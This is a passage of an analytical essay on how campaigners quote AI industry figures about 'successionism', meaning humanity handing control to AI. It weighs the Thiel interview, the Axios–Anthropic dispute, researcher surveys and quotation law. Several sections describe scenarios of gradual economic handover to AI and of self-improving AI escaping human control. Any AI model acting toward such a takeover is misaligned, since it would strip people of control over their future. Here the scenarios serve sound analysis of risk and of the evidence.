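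It is still fair to say that Altman thought AI could be disastrous and went on to build it, but that has nothing to do with successionism. Campaigners can reasonably ask him to explain his decision, and he can reasonably answer that he hoped to make AI safer.

### Thiel's pause

Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, gave the interview to Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. According to Complex, he had been arguing that AI was better than the alternative, "nothing at all". Douthat brought up enthusiasts who see AI as a way to transcend "our mortal flesh" and a step towards a successor species or a merger of mind and machine. When he then suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel paused.

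"You're hesitating," Douthat said. As Thiel tried to gather his thoughts, Douthat added, "This is a long hesitation." When Douthat asked again, more plainly, whether the human race should survive, Thiel said, "Yes."

The exchange suits a short video because a billionaire seems unable to answer a very easy question. On Straight White American Jesus, a podcast, a speaker recalled that the interview "was clipped endlessly". The same speaker considers Thiel's view of things very destructive, but also complains about people who reduce him to the label "Nazi". A clip that stops at "long hesitation" is a clipped quotation, meaning that its words are accurate but their sense changes because the surrounding words are missing. Viewers have to guess the answer, and many will probably guess "no".

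Written commentary can have the same effect. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* says that Thiel hesitated when Douthat asked "whether the human race should survive", and that he was "genuinely weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction". In Complex's account, Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would *prefer* the human race to endure, and said yes when Douthat asked whether it should survive. The two questions are similar, but the mistake matters because the article bases so much on the pause. The article also states what Thiel was thinking while he was silent, which nobody could learn from a recording.

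The preceding conversation suggests a more ordinary explanation. Douthat had just been talking about merging with machines, and someone who hopes for that may not know whether the result would count as the human race enduring. The same ambiguity weakens Thiel's "Yes", since he may have been counting people most listeners would not recognise as human. The full version shows that he did not reject human survival, but it doesn't show what he thinks survival requires.

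The defences of Thiel are weaker than the attacks. A poster who opened a message-board discussion called *Thiel Interview In New York Times* said that some of Douthat's questions were so general that they were hard to answer. Some questions about the future of humanity are that general, but "Should the human race survive?" is not. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale, a more prominent defender, praises Thiel's intellectual confidence in using difficult biblical ideas. But Lonsdale is defending Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist, and someone could find those worth hearing and still be troubled by the pause.

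Lonsdale also quotes a more useful sentence from the same interview. Thiel told Douthat that "one-world governance" is people's default political solution to existential risks, and Lonsdale takes this as a clue to why Thiel lectures on the Antichrist. If Lonsdale is right, Thiel sees that solution as a menace. Thiel's remark is a stated position that he can defend, and it is better evidence than his silence of how he might respond to safety advocates, because a worldwide pause on superintelligence would need governments to cooperate closely.

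The clip shows only that a powerful technology investor found it surprisingly hard to say he wanted humanity to endure, and then said it should survive. An interviewer would have good reason to ask him in what form, but the pause is not enough evidence to list him as a successionist.

### When a joke is still evidence

"He was joking" is often a complete answer to someone who quotes a joke about extinction as evidence of the speaker's views. The joke alone is weak evidence that the speaker wants AI to replace us, because someone who dreads that outcome could tell the same joke. Repeated tellings add less evidence than they might seem to, because people repeat jokes that get a laugh.

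The defence fails when the speaker has also said the same thing seriously. The serious statement then provides most of the evidence. The jokes also show that he is comfortable with the idea in public and didn't just express it once in an essay he has since forgotten. Verdon could not dismiss his posts about non-human consciousness as a character's lines, because the notes give the same view with reasons.

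The joke and the serious statement also have to make the same point. In both of his, Altman said that AI could end the world, and in neither did he suggest that it should. His remarks matter more than Verdon's because he now runs OpenAI, whereas Verdon's company raised about $14 million in seed funding, according to Reason, far less than the leading laboratories spend. A campaigner can therefore tell a legislator that the head of OpenAI was warning about catastrophe before the company existed, and that he also joked about it. The campaigner should quote the joke alongside his call for $100 billion in safety research, so that the legislator can see which part he meant.

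## Predictions read as wishes: the dispute over Anthropic in November 2026

Altman has also written about how humanity might lose its place. In a 2017 blog post, he said that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with machines. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system.) The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes both halves and explains that Altman saw merging as our best chance of survival. Quoting only the first half would make the outcome he hoped to avoid look like his goal.

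People can misread statements about a handover in the same way. Someone who says AI will one day run the world may be predicting a handover they would give up a lot to stop, accepting one because they think the alternatives are worse, or wanting one even if people could safely stay in charge. The dispute over Anthropic was largely about which of these attitudes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed.

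### How a handover could happen without anyone wanting it

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described the forecast a month earlier in his Harvard lecture on the "silent consensus". In the written version that OpenAI published, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any human competitor, even one that uses AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to let the machines run it. If this happens throughout the economy, competition forces people to give up control of commerce, and the market may come to serve machines as much as it serves humans. Ball says no one knows what would follow. The machines might look after people well, or people might become less and less able to influence anything.

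Nobody in this account has to approve of the result, since even a manager who hates it has to keep up with competitors. Ball can therefore say that many people in the industry expect the end of human primacy without accusing them of hoping for it.

Ball does not share their resignation. "I despise the silent consensus," he told his audience, according to The Harvard Crimson. He argued that people who hold it have overestimated the speed of change, because five or ten years ago they would probably have expected systems as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment. That is a reason to doubt their timing, but the handover could still happen slowly. Ball admitted that he could be wrong. If autonomous companies began to beat human ones, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

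The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture, adds a detail that seems to contradict him. It reports that Ball said many people in the industry regard AI control of most economic and political decisions as the "best case scenario". Someone who thinks the only alternative is extinction can call benevolent machine rule the best case and still dislike it, so the phrase may not express approval, even though it sounds that way.

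### "Not my preferred outcome"

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) opens by quoting an unnamed man who seems to think this. He builds AI at one of the big laboratories, and he told Teslo that people could no longer stop superintelligence. The only future he could see for humanity after that was permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but it was "still much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die.

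He prefers human control to AI rule, and AI rule to extinction. He accepts a handover because he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence, which rules out his first choice. If governments offered a pause they could enforce, his ranking would give him a reason to support it. Quoting only "still much better" would make him sound like an enthusiast.

Teslo distinguishes this attitude from successionism, which she says does not seem popular or common, although she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place. She writes that most people want humanity to survive, but that an alarming number of those she has met think success means entrusting humanity's future to AI. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her impression of what is common there depends heavily on whom she met.

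Teslo also quotes Scott Alexander, who does want a handover, but only on a condition. He wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with human interests, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent. If she is right, Alexander's condition will never be met and his preference has no practical effect. Quoting him without the condition would misrepresent him as an advocate of giving power to whichever system a company builds next.

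### What Axios reported

On 25 November, six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, the news site Axios published *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, 2026). It described as "a common view inside Anthropic" the idea that people should let superintelligent AI take over some of their decisions, and reported that executives elsewhere were resisting it. Mills relied on unnamed sources, an old slide and Amodei's public remarks.

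The anonymous sources were "people familiar with internal discussions", who could be employees or outsiders who had heard about the discussions. They said that a consensus had developed "among some employees", which could mean a dozen people or half the company, that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. Because this combines a forecast with a recommendation, readers can't tell how many employees merely expect a handover and how many favour one.

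The story's headline, about a clash over "surrendering human free will", is stronger than anything they said. The mention of free will comes from the critics in the article, who say that giving up some decisions would put us on a slippery slope to losing it. The headline presents their fear about where the view leads as the view itself. Torres did the same to people who want posthumans.

The slide came to light in a lawsuit. In Mills's account, it gave "utopia ruled by god in a box" as the company's idea of a better future. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who interviewed Sutton for *Jacobin*, gives a fuller version in Obsolete and attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. In that version, Kaplan asked "What is our vision for a better world" in 5, 10 or 15 years, with the words about utopia in brackets after "world" and "(=infinity!?)" after the 15.

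The words in brackets may be Kaplan's real answer, a placeholder, or a joke about how grand the question was. The phrase is odd because a god that rules a utopia is in charge, but a god in a box is presumably under somebody's control. Mills's shorter version leaves out the question, which makes the words look like settled company policy. Lovely used the slide better by publicly asking Amodei whether he and Kaplan disavow the view, which gives them a chance to explain it. Amodei had not answered when Lovely published.

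### Amodei's remarks and the word "should"

Amodei's statements are better evidence than the sources or the slide because they are public. Mills presents them as Amodei naming areas where he thinks "the best choice will be for humans to step back", but in some of them Amodei expresses no preference.

In November 2024, Amodei predicted that AI systems "will be the PIs" (principal investigators, the scientists who run research groups) and that "they'll be ordering humans" or other AI systems around. Earlier in the story, Mills summarises his position as AI "should oversee research", but the remark she quotes does not include the word "should".

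The same summary says that AI should potentially distribute economic resources. Mills bases this on Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". In the passage she quotes, AI systems share out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Mills herself describes this as one possible future economy, and she notes Amodei's qualification that the distribution could be "derived from human values". A campaigner could therefore fairly say that Amodei has contemplated an economy in which AI decides what people receive, but would need other evidence to say that he wants one.

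Amodei's remark about life-critical decisions does express a wish. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, he said of cases where lives or safety are at stake that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But the meaning of "it" is unclear. Mills takes it to mean decision-making, which might include anything from braking a car to declaring a war. If Amodei was talking about driving or medical diagnosis, he was saying that machines should do dangerous jobs once they can do them more safely than people, and many people who would hate to live under an AI government would agree. The article links to a point about 24 minutes into the recording. Anyone who wants to use the remark should listen from a little before that point to find out what "it" was.

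Mills also reports that Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may one day be necessary if adversaries deploy them first. That is a grim, conditional judgement about war, not a wish for machines to govern. To her credit, she includes his statement that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even when people make worse decisions than AI would, which is hard to reconcile with a general desire to hand control to AI.

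### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea".

His reason was that nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange for efficiency or security. Supporters of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says his objection would hold even if it were true. He applies the same argument to government by AI. This directly contradicts the reasoning Mills attributes to him and others, that keeping control becomes irrational once AI demonstrably does better.

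Amodei then accused Axios of confusing governing with automating tasks. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He said he had mixed views on this kind of automation, which could save many lives but could also put people out of work too quickly. He was especially wary of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI systems, because the technology might then improve faster than people could control it.

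Amodei had an obvious motive to deny the story. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price on the day he posted. But he could point to essays and interviews from before the dispute in which he called for democratic control of AI, so he did not invent the position for the occasion. He also pointed out that he had refused to let Anthropic's existing models be used for autonomous weapons, despite legal sanctions. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the company was still in a legal battle with the White House over restrictions on military use of its models. A position that a company has held despite legal sanctions deserves more weight than a post on X, though this one concerns weapons and is little evidence of his views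 on who should govern.

Amodei's reply covers his own beliefs but not those of his employees, which were the main thing Axios's sources had described. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that an Axios spokesperson told *Newsweek* the outlet stood by the story. Amodei also cites "Machines of Loving Grace" for its section on democracy, but does not mention its passage about distributing resources. That passage fits his distinction badly, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, and most people would say that an AI that did this for a whole economy was governing.

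His distinction doesn't protect against a gradual loss of control either. In Ball's example, companies automate one task after another until people no longer control the economy, even though nobody decided to put AI in charge. Someone can sincerely oppose government by AI and still sell the systems that bring it about. That would be a serious criticism of Amodei's business, but it would not show that he wants the outcome.

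### When the industry does the attributing

Amodei ended by accusing some chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control while their products differed little from anyone else's. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

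The executives' public statements show little apparent disagreement about a handover. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the phrase Amodei used, at a *New York Times* conference that month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" in a long post about the dangers of superintelligence, which Common Dreams describes. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of the post but noted that Wang didn't mention Meta slowing down or stopping. His comment supports Amodei's complaint, at least about Meta.

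Mills acknowledges that the critics had not named Anthropic. She connects their remarks to the company by saying they were aimed at what "some have come to see" as Amodei's worldview. She therefore reports that Altman and Wang oppose a handover and that unnamed people think Amodei favours one, but not that Altman or Wang accused him of it.

Ball came closer to an accusation. He told Axios that the silent consensus was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and that some people think it is good. In October, according to the *Crimson*, he had attributed the consensus to the AI industry, which includes his own employer. In November he attributed it to people concerned with safety, and Axios quoted him in a story about a competitor whose reputation rests on safety. Both statements may be true, since many people belong to both groups. But Axios printed no names or numbers from him.

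Critics object when safety advocates make claims like this without evidence. If a campaigner said that indifference to human control was extraordinarily common in AI companies and cited nobody, the companies would call it a caricature. Ball doesn't name even an unrepresentative person whose views readers could look up. He may know these circles well, and his job at OpenAI doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask him for evidence. Amodei's countercharge is also vague about which executives he means, though people can partly test it by comparing what the companies sell. Mills also reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated with talk of turning over decisions because it feeds a public backlash, so part of their objection may be to the talk rather than to the handover itself.

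Axios included Elon Musk to show that executives outside Anthropic are divided. He had recently repeated his prediction that once superintelligence arrives, humans will be "like pet Labradors". NDTV Profit interprets this as a warning about humans' standing, which is plausible, since Musk also supports technology that would boost human brains. But the comparison alone doesn't show how he feels about that future. Pet Labradors decide almost nothing, but they are fed and loved, so a speaker could use the comparison to frighten an audience or to comfort it.

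Teslo also quotes Musk as saying that it would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" if superintelligence spread to the stars. This remark deserves more attention because the word "success" expresses approval, which the remark about Labradors does not, and because Musk controls a company that builds advanced AI. Teslo concludes only that Musk "seems" to have made peace with our replacement. The quotation leaves unclear what would happen to the people left behind, and seven months earlier Musk had told a jury that he helped start OpenAI because Page's indifference to human survival alarmed him. An interviewer could ask him which attitude he now holds.

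### Lovely's argument from what Anthropic builds

Lovely's main argument against Amodei is that he is building machines meant to do all human work, and nobody voted for that. In Lovely's view, a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build them. Promises about who will govern the machines afterwards come too late, because the most important decision has already been made without the public. This argument does not require anyone to know what Amodei secretly wants.

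Lovely supports this with Amodei's own timetable. In a February podcast, Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into the constitution of Claude, the document setting out the values Anthropic wants its AI to have, but said he would not do this today because the legislative process is so slow. In September he told CBS that he favoured some kind of joint governance by democratic countries, which would be "the work of years". Yet he has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, the technology will arrive well before the institutions meant to govern it. Anthropic once helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the constitution, but the company decided what to do with their answers.

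Amodei could object that the public rarely votes on whether to develop a technology, and that nobody held a referendum on the smartphone. Lovely would presumably answer that smartphone makers did not think their product might cause human extinction, whereas he says Amodei chose to pursue AI while believing that it might. This is a strong criticism of what Amodei is doing, but it would be just as strong against a developer who loathed the idea of AI rule, so it isn't evidence of what Amodei hopes for.

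Lovely's wording sometimes hides this. He says that Amodei is trying to "replace us with machines", but his evidence is Amodei's description of AI as a "general labor substitute for humans", which is about jobs. Because the article also discusses a god ruling utopia, some readers will think "replace us" is about more than jobs.

The two men disagree less about handing particular decisions to AI than their exchange suggests. Lovely accepts that if robot surgeons were always better, it might become unethical to let people operate. He objects to a small group of technologists making such choices permanently and for everyone. Amodei likewise wrote that no single decision-maker should settle which tasks to automate. They disagree about whether Anthropic is already making that choice by building the technology.

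### The MisAnthropic Statement

Several safety advocates had attacked Anthropic a week before the Axios story. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the "MisAnthropic Statement". The National says at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed it, and the Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* names Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and the leadership of ControlAI among the signatories. The statement's title puns on "misanthrope", a person who dislikes humanity, so a reader might expect it to contain remarks about succession.

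This short statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could "concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) quotes a further sentence in Spanish, which says that the company uses its image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that benefit only itself. The passages that journalists quoted do not mention the slide, Amodei's remark about life-critical cases or an economy run by AI.

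Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* sets out the grounds for the accusation. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if safety measures were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York. People can check such claims against the company's policies and the legislative record without knowing what future anyone at Anthropic wants.

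Tegmark's own comment was less careful. He said that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improving AI in public but "in private" boast to prospective investors that it gives them a competitive advantage. According to Mint, the company described this advantage in its filing with the US securities regulator. If that is what Tegmark meant, the boast was public, and his case is stronger because anyone can read the filing.

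Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, as another signatory of the statement Soares signed. The two could agree that Anthropic had broken its promises. They could hardly have agreed on a text that condemned the company for being willing to see humans replaced, since Verdon would welcome non-human successors.

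## How common the view is and how common readers think it is

David Price called successionism a niche position, while the Vox report on the "worthy successor" symposium said it was not a fringe view. To find out which description is closer, somebody would have to ask a representative sample of AI builders whether it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers about related subjects, such as the chance of extinction, how soon people should build AGI, and how we should treat a machine that has feelings, but the answers to those questions tell us very little about how many of the researchers are successionists.

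### Expecting extinction and accepting it

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys, conducted in autumn 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published in at least one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

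Campaigners can fairly cite this as evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously. But the researchers were estimating how likely the outcome was, not saying how they would feel about it. Two people could both answer 10%, even if one was horrified by the prospect and the other was consoled that machines would carry on. A successionist could also give a very low figure because he expects humans and AIs to live together for a long time or thinks progress will stall.

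People sometimes mistake the probabilities in these surveys for shares of people. As AI Impacts explains in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, a median of 5% means that the middle researcher sees a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, not that 5% of researchers expect one. If 100 researchers all said 5%, the median would be 5% even though none of them expected that outcome. If five were certain of it and the other 95 ruled it out, 5% would expect it but the median would be zero. In both cases, there may be no successionists among the researchers.

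Grace and colleagues also asked about the long-term value of AI progress. Of their respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, although 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. These figures don't show how many respondents were successionists, because a successionist may disagree with everyone else about which outcomes are good. One who thinks a universe full of happy machines would be wonderful might count a future without people as extremely good. Another might notice that the researchers running the survey regard extinction as extremely bad, and answer in their terms. Any successionists in the sample could therefore be among the optimists or the pessimists, and the totals would look much the same.

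Another problem is that the survey's question about extinction also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article reports that researchers, including one who had taken part, criticized this framing for making AI look more dangerous than it is. The framing also makes successionists hard to count, because people can accept one of these outcomes without accepting the other. The AI builder whom Teslo quotes accepts only one, so he could not accurately answer yes or no if asked whether "extinction or disempowerment" would be acceptable.

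### Wanting AI soon, and caring about machines

Support for building AGI as fast as possible is also an unreliable measure of how common successionism is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave 111 experts four options: never build AGI, build it eventually but not soon, build it soon but not as fast as possible, or develop more powerful systems as fast as possible. Field found little consensus within or between professional groups. Some successionists would choose the last option, but so might someone who hopes that AGI will cure a parent's illness. And a person who wants a worthy successor might choose "eventually, but not soon" because nobody yet knows how to build one.

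Field's respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, none of which was about replacing humanity. The closest was that some AIs, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", meaning beings whose welfare we should care about. Overall, 57% agreed and 21% disagreed. The breakdown by profession suggests that this agreement is not a sign of AI experts transferring their loyalty to machines. On a scale from one to five, AI safety researchers gave the statement an average of 4.29, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. The safety researchers were also by far the least likely to think that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. They made up less than a tenth of the respondents, so the comparison depends on about ten people at most, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if concern for machines made people careless about humans.

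Field also found that experts who compared future AIs to species rather than tools tended to be the ones who worried about losing control of them. So someone in the industry who calls AI a new species may well be expressing alarm.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI systems that can have experiences, such as pleasure and pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Among the researchers, 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 59% disagreed. Among the public, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed. Someone can reject the idea that developers should never build such systems and still want people to stay in charge of them, so it would be careless to cite these results as evidence that most AI researchers want to create a conscious rival to humanity.

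Other answers in the same survey suggest that most researchers do want that. Both the researchers and the public gave the least support to granting such systems autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, or computing rights such as access to energy and self-development. Computing rights had the support of 35% of the researchers and 49% of the public. Both groups were also much less willing to protect these systems than to protect animals or the environment. People who wanted machines to replace humans would presumably support giving them access to energy. This isn't proof, because a successionist may think that superior beings won't need our permission. But the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers in general put machines before people.

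Another drawback is that all three surveys mostly reached academics. Grace and colleagues and Dreksler and colleagues recruited people who had published in leading AI venues, so they would have missed engineers at large companies who never publish. About two thirds of Field's respondents were academic researchers, and only 16% came from industry. Some of the answers are also getting old, and attitudes to replacement could change as fast as researchers' forecasts did. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

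### Critch's estimate

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked on controlling AI since 2012, wrote in 2024 that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem to feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

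Critch heard these people himself, so his account is better evidence than the summary Tristan Harris read out from an unnamed friend. His colleagues may also have told him things they would never tell a reporter. He names none of them, but if he is remembering honestly, several AI developers think AI *should* replace us, which is successionism in the strongest sense.

His percentages deserve much less trust. The range is very wide, since 10% is ten times 1%. He does not say that he kept a tally, and the people who discuss extinction with a specialist are not a random sample of developers. Successionists might seek him out because they enjoy the argument, or avoid him because they know he will object. Memory probably exaggerates the share, because a colleague who says humanity should go is easier to remember than the many who assume it should stay and have no reason to mention it.

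Critch also counts some people who would not be successionists on the usual definition. He lists selfishness among the attitudes that can lead someone to accept extinction, and compares selfish people to tobacco companies that get rich by making others sick. A selfish developer may be willing to risk everyone's life for money or fame without thinking that replacing humanity would be good, or even morally acceptable. An argument about the value of human life would probably not change that developer's behaviour.

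Critch's figures also don't suggest that AI developers are unusual. In the same essay, he predicts that between 1% and 10% of *all* humans will gradually come to tolerate an economy that no longer serves people, until AI replaces them too. That is a guess about the future, while his figure for developers is about the present, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But an advocate who quotes the developer figure to show that the AI industry is full of misanthropes ought to know that Critch expects much the same from everybody else, and that even if 10% is right, nine developers in ten don't feel this way.

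### Why a rare view is hard to count

A survey would be better than one man's recollection, but hard to do well. The first difficulty is wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two questions sound nearly the same, but the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

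If such a small change can move an answer by almost seventy years, the wording of a question about replacement could matter even more. "Would it be acceptable if humanity gradually gave way to its AI descendants?" would probably attract far more agreement than "Would it be acceptable if AI killed everyone?" A safety campaign and an AI company could each commission an honest survey and get very different results. A sensible survey would include several versions of the question, with at least one specifying whether the people now alive would die.

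Surveys also miss the people who don't reply. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, as did about 17% of those invited to take the 2022 survey by AI Impacts. Low response rates matter most when the subject of the survey affects who replies, as a taboo subject easily could. Suppose that 2% of the replies come from successionists. If successionists were half as likely to reply as other people, because they feared exposure, their true share would be about 4%. If they were twice as likely to reply, because they were keen to spread their ideas, it would be about 1%. Promising anonymity would help with the fear of exposure, but it wouldn't stop keen successionists from being overrepresented.

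Small samples add more uncertainty. If two respondents out of 100 say they would welcome replacement, the share in the wider profession could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%, even if everyone who received the survey replied.

Jokes and careless answers can also badly distort a survey about a rare opinion. If one respondent in fifty clicks the wrong box or claims to want human extinction as a joke, the survey will show 2% successionists even if the profession has none. The same number of bad answers would barely affect a finding that 70% of researchers believe something. To catch such answers, the survey team could ask the question twice in different words and invite anyone who says yes to explain why.

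Insiders can be wrong about how common a view is among their colleagues. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the public to estimate what other people would say about when AI will have experiences. Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the real medians, although each group judged its own members accurately in one version of the task. Researchers can talk about that subject openly, and they are likely to be worse at estimating how many of their colleagues hold a view that people mostly admit to in private. This is a reason to be cautious about anyone's impression of what "everybody" in San Francisco thinks.

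### Ten quotations from a thousand builders

Someone who reads a campaign leaflet knows much less about AI builders than an insider does. Suppose there are 1,000 AI builders and 20 of them, or 2%, are successionists. A campaign group prints a leaflet containing only accurate quotations from ten of the 20. The reader has now read the words of ten AI builders, all of whom would accept the replacement of humanity.

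The right conclusion depends on how the group chose the ten. If it had drawn ten names at random from the 1,000, there would be about an 82% chance that none was a successionist, and a far less than one in a trillion chance that all ten were. So a reader who mistook the ten for a random sample would have excellent grounds for the false conclusion that most AI builders are successionists.

In fact the group went looking for successionists, and it could have printed the same leaflet if there had been 800 of them.

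Readers of a campaign's quotations may later remember seeing many people in AI endorse successionism and hardly anyone disagree, even though few of them would consciously assume that the campaign had picked the quotations at random.

The group could correct the impression by adding that about 20 of the 1,000 people who build AI hold this view, so that readers can judge the number against the total. Writing "ten out of 1,000" would halve the true share, because it would count the ten successionists the group failed to find as people who disagree.

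Readers can also misjudge the other 980 people. Perhaps 600 of them reject successionism and 380 have never thought about it. A critic who said that 98% of AI builders oppose the replacement of humanity would be making the campaigners' mistake in reverse, by treating the silence of those 380 as disagreement.

An experiment could measure how often real readers make these mistakes. A psychologist could show one group the ten quotations, a second group the same quotations with the denominator, and a third group a neutral description of the AI industry, then ask everyone to estimate how many of the 1,000 builders are successionists. If the second group's estimates were as high as the first's, adding the denominator would be honest but ineffective, and a campaigner who wanted to avoid misleading people would have to do something else, such as quoting builders who disagree.

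The same method could test whether seeing the full context corrects the impression left by a clipped quotation. One group would watch only Peter Thiel's hesitation, a second would watch the whole exchange, and a third would watch the clip and then, a few days later, the whole exchange. If the third group still had a lower opinion of Thiel than the second, the context would not have fully corrected the first impression. People who share a clip often defend themselves by pointing out that the full interview is online. This defence works only if viewers look up the interview and change their minds after seeing it.

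Even if we knew exactly what share of builders are successionists, we wouldn't know how much influence they have. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 builders decide which models their companies train and release. If the 20 successionists were scattered through the profession at random, the chance that at least one of them was among those ten would be about 18%. But companies don't appoint their leaders at random. The share would be 2% whether all 20 were junior engineers or one of them ran the largest laboratory.

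An anonymous survey of the whole profession can't show whether a particular person is a successionist, because the people who run it have promised not to reveal who said what. A figure of 2% doesn't rebut evidence that a named chief executive sincerely holds the view, and a figure of 30% wouldn't show that any of the ten decision-makers holds it.

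## Rules for fair quotation in advocacy

Campaigners who quote successionists have no code of their own. Journalists, charities and libel courts have rules about quotation, but these cover only some campaigners and only some of the ways a quotation can mislead.

### Which rules bind a campaigner

The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* tells American reporters to label advocacy, to provide access to source material where relevant and appropriate, and never to "deliberately distort facts or context". According to iMediaEthics' *New Ethics Code for U.S. Society of Professional Journalists*, the revised code also calls for original sources and fact checking. A reporter who lets readers mistake Max Tegmark's paraphrase of Larry Page for Page's own words falls short of that standard. But the Society calls the code "not a set of rules", so it only guides reporters, and campaigners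 who have never claimed to be reporters can ignore it.

Charity law is stricter. The Charity Commission for England and Wales allows emotive or controversial material, but says in its *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* that such material must be factually accurate and have a legitimate evidence base. The commission uses "must" only for legal and regulatory requirements. If a charity printed ten accurate quotations under the headline "AI builders want us gone", the headline would still have no evidence base. The guidance doesn't require a charity to explain its full position in every advertisement, because there is often no room. A charity could therefore quote one sentence from Richard Sutton without summarising his philosophy, provided the sentence did not mislead on its own.

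Many campaigners are outside the commission's jurisdiction. Some are abroad, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Others cannot become charities, because the commission refuses to register organisations whose purpose is to change the law or government policy. It gives the example of a group set up to oppose a new airport runway. It would probably also refuse a group that existed only to obtain a legal ban on superintelligence, so the rule about evidence does not apply to campaigners whose sole purpose is to change the law. The British advertising code has applied to pressure groups as well as charities since 1993, but it covers advertisements and direct marketing, not speeches to legislators.

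Opponents could also use these rules to harass a charity. In *Charities and campaigning* (2026), the Charity Commission promises to assess every concern it receives, but refuses to be drawn into complaints that "seek to weaponise the legitimate work of charities". A hostile complaint about a quotation would therefore get some attention, but a charity that had kept a link to the source could answer it quickly.

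Libel law applies to charities and other campaigners. The leading American decision on altered quotations is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a profile in which the journalist Janet Malcolm quoted him as saying he was like an "intellectual gigolo". The phrase does not appear in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. On the tapes, he said that two senior figures in psychoanalysis had found him "a private asset but a public liability". In another passage of the profile, a colleague urges Masson to keep quiet about losing his job because silence is honourable, and Masson comments that the colleague "had the wrong man". Malcolm had left out the colleague's hint that silence might get Masson his job back, so readers could not tell that he was also turning down a possible reward.

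Reporters have to tidy up what people say, so the Court treated an alteration as a falsehood only if it produced "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Five of the six disputed passages, including these two, differed enough from the tapes for a jury to consider them. The Court added that even an exact quotation can distort the speaker's meaning if it is taken out of context.

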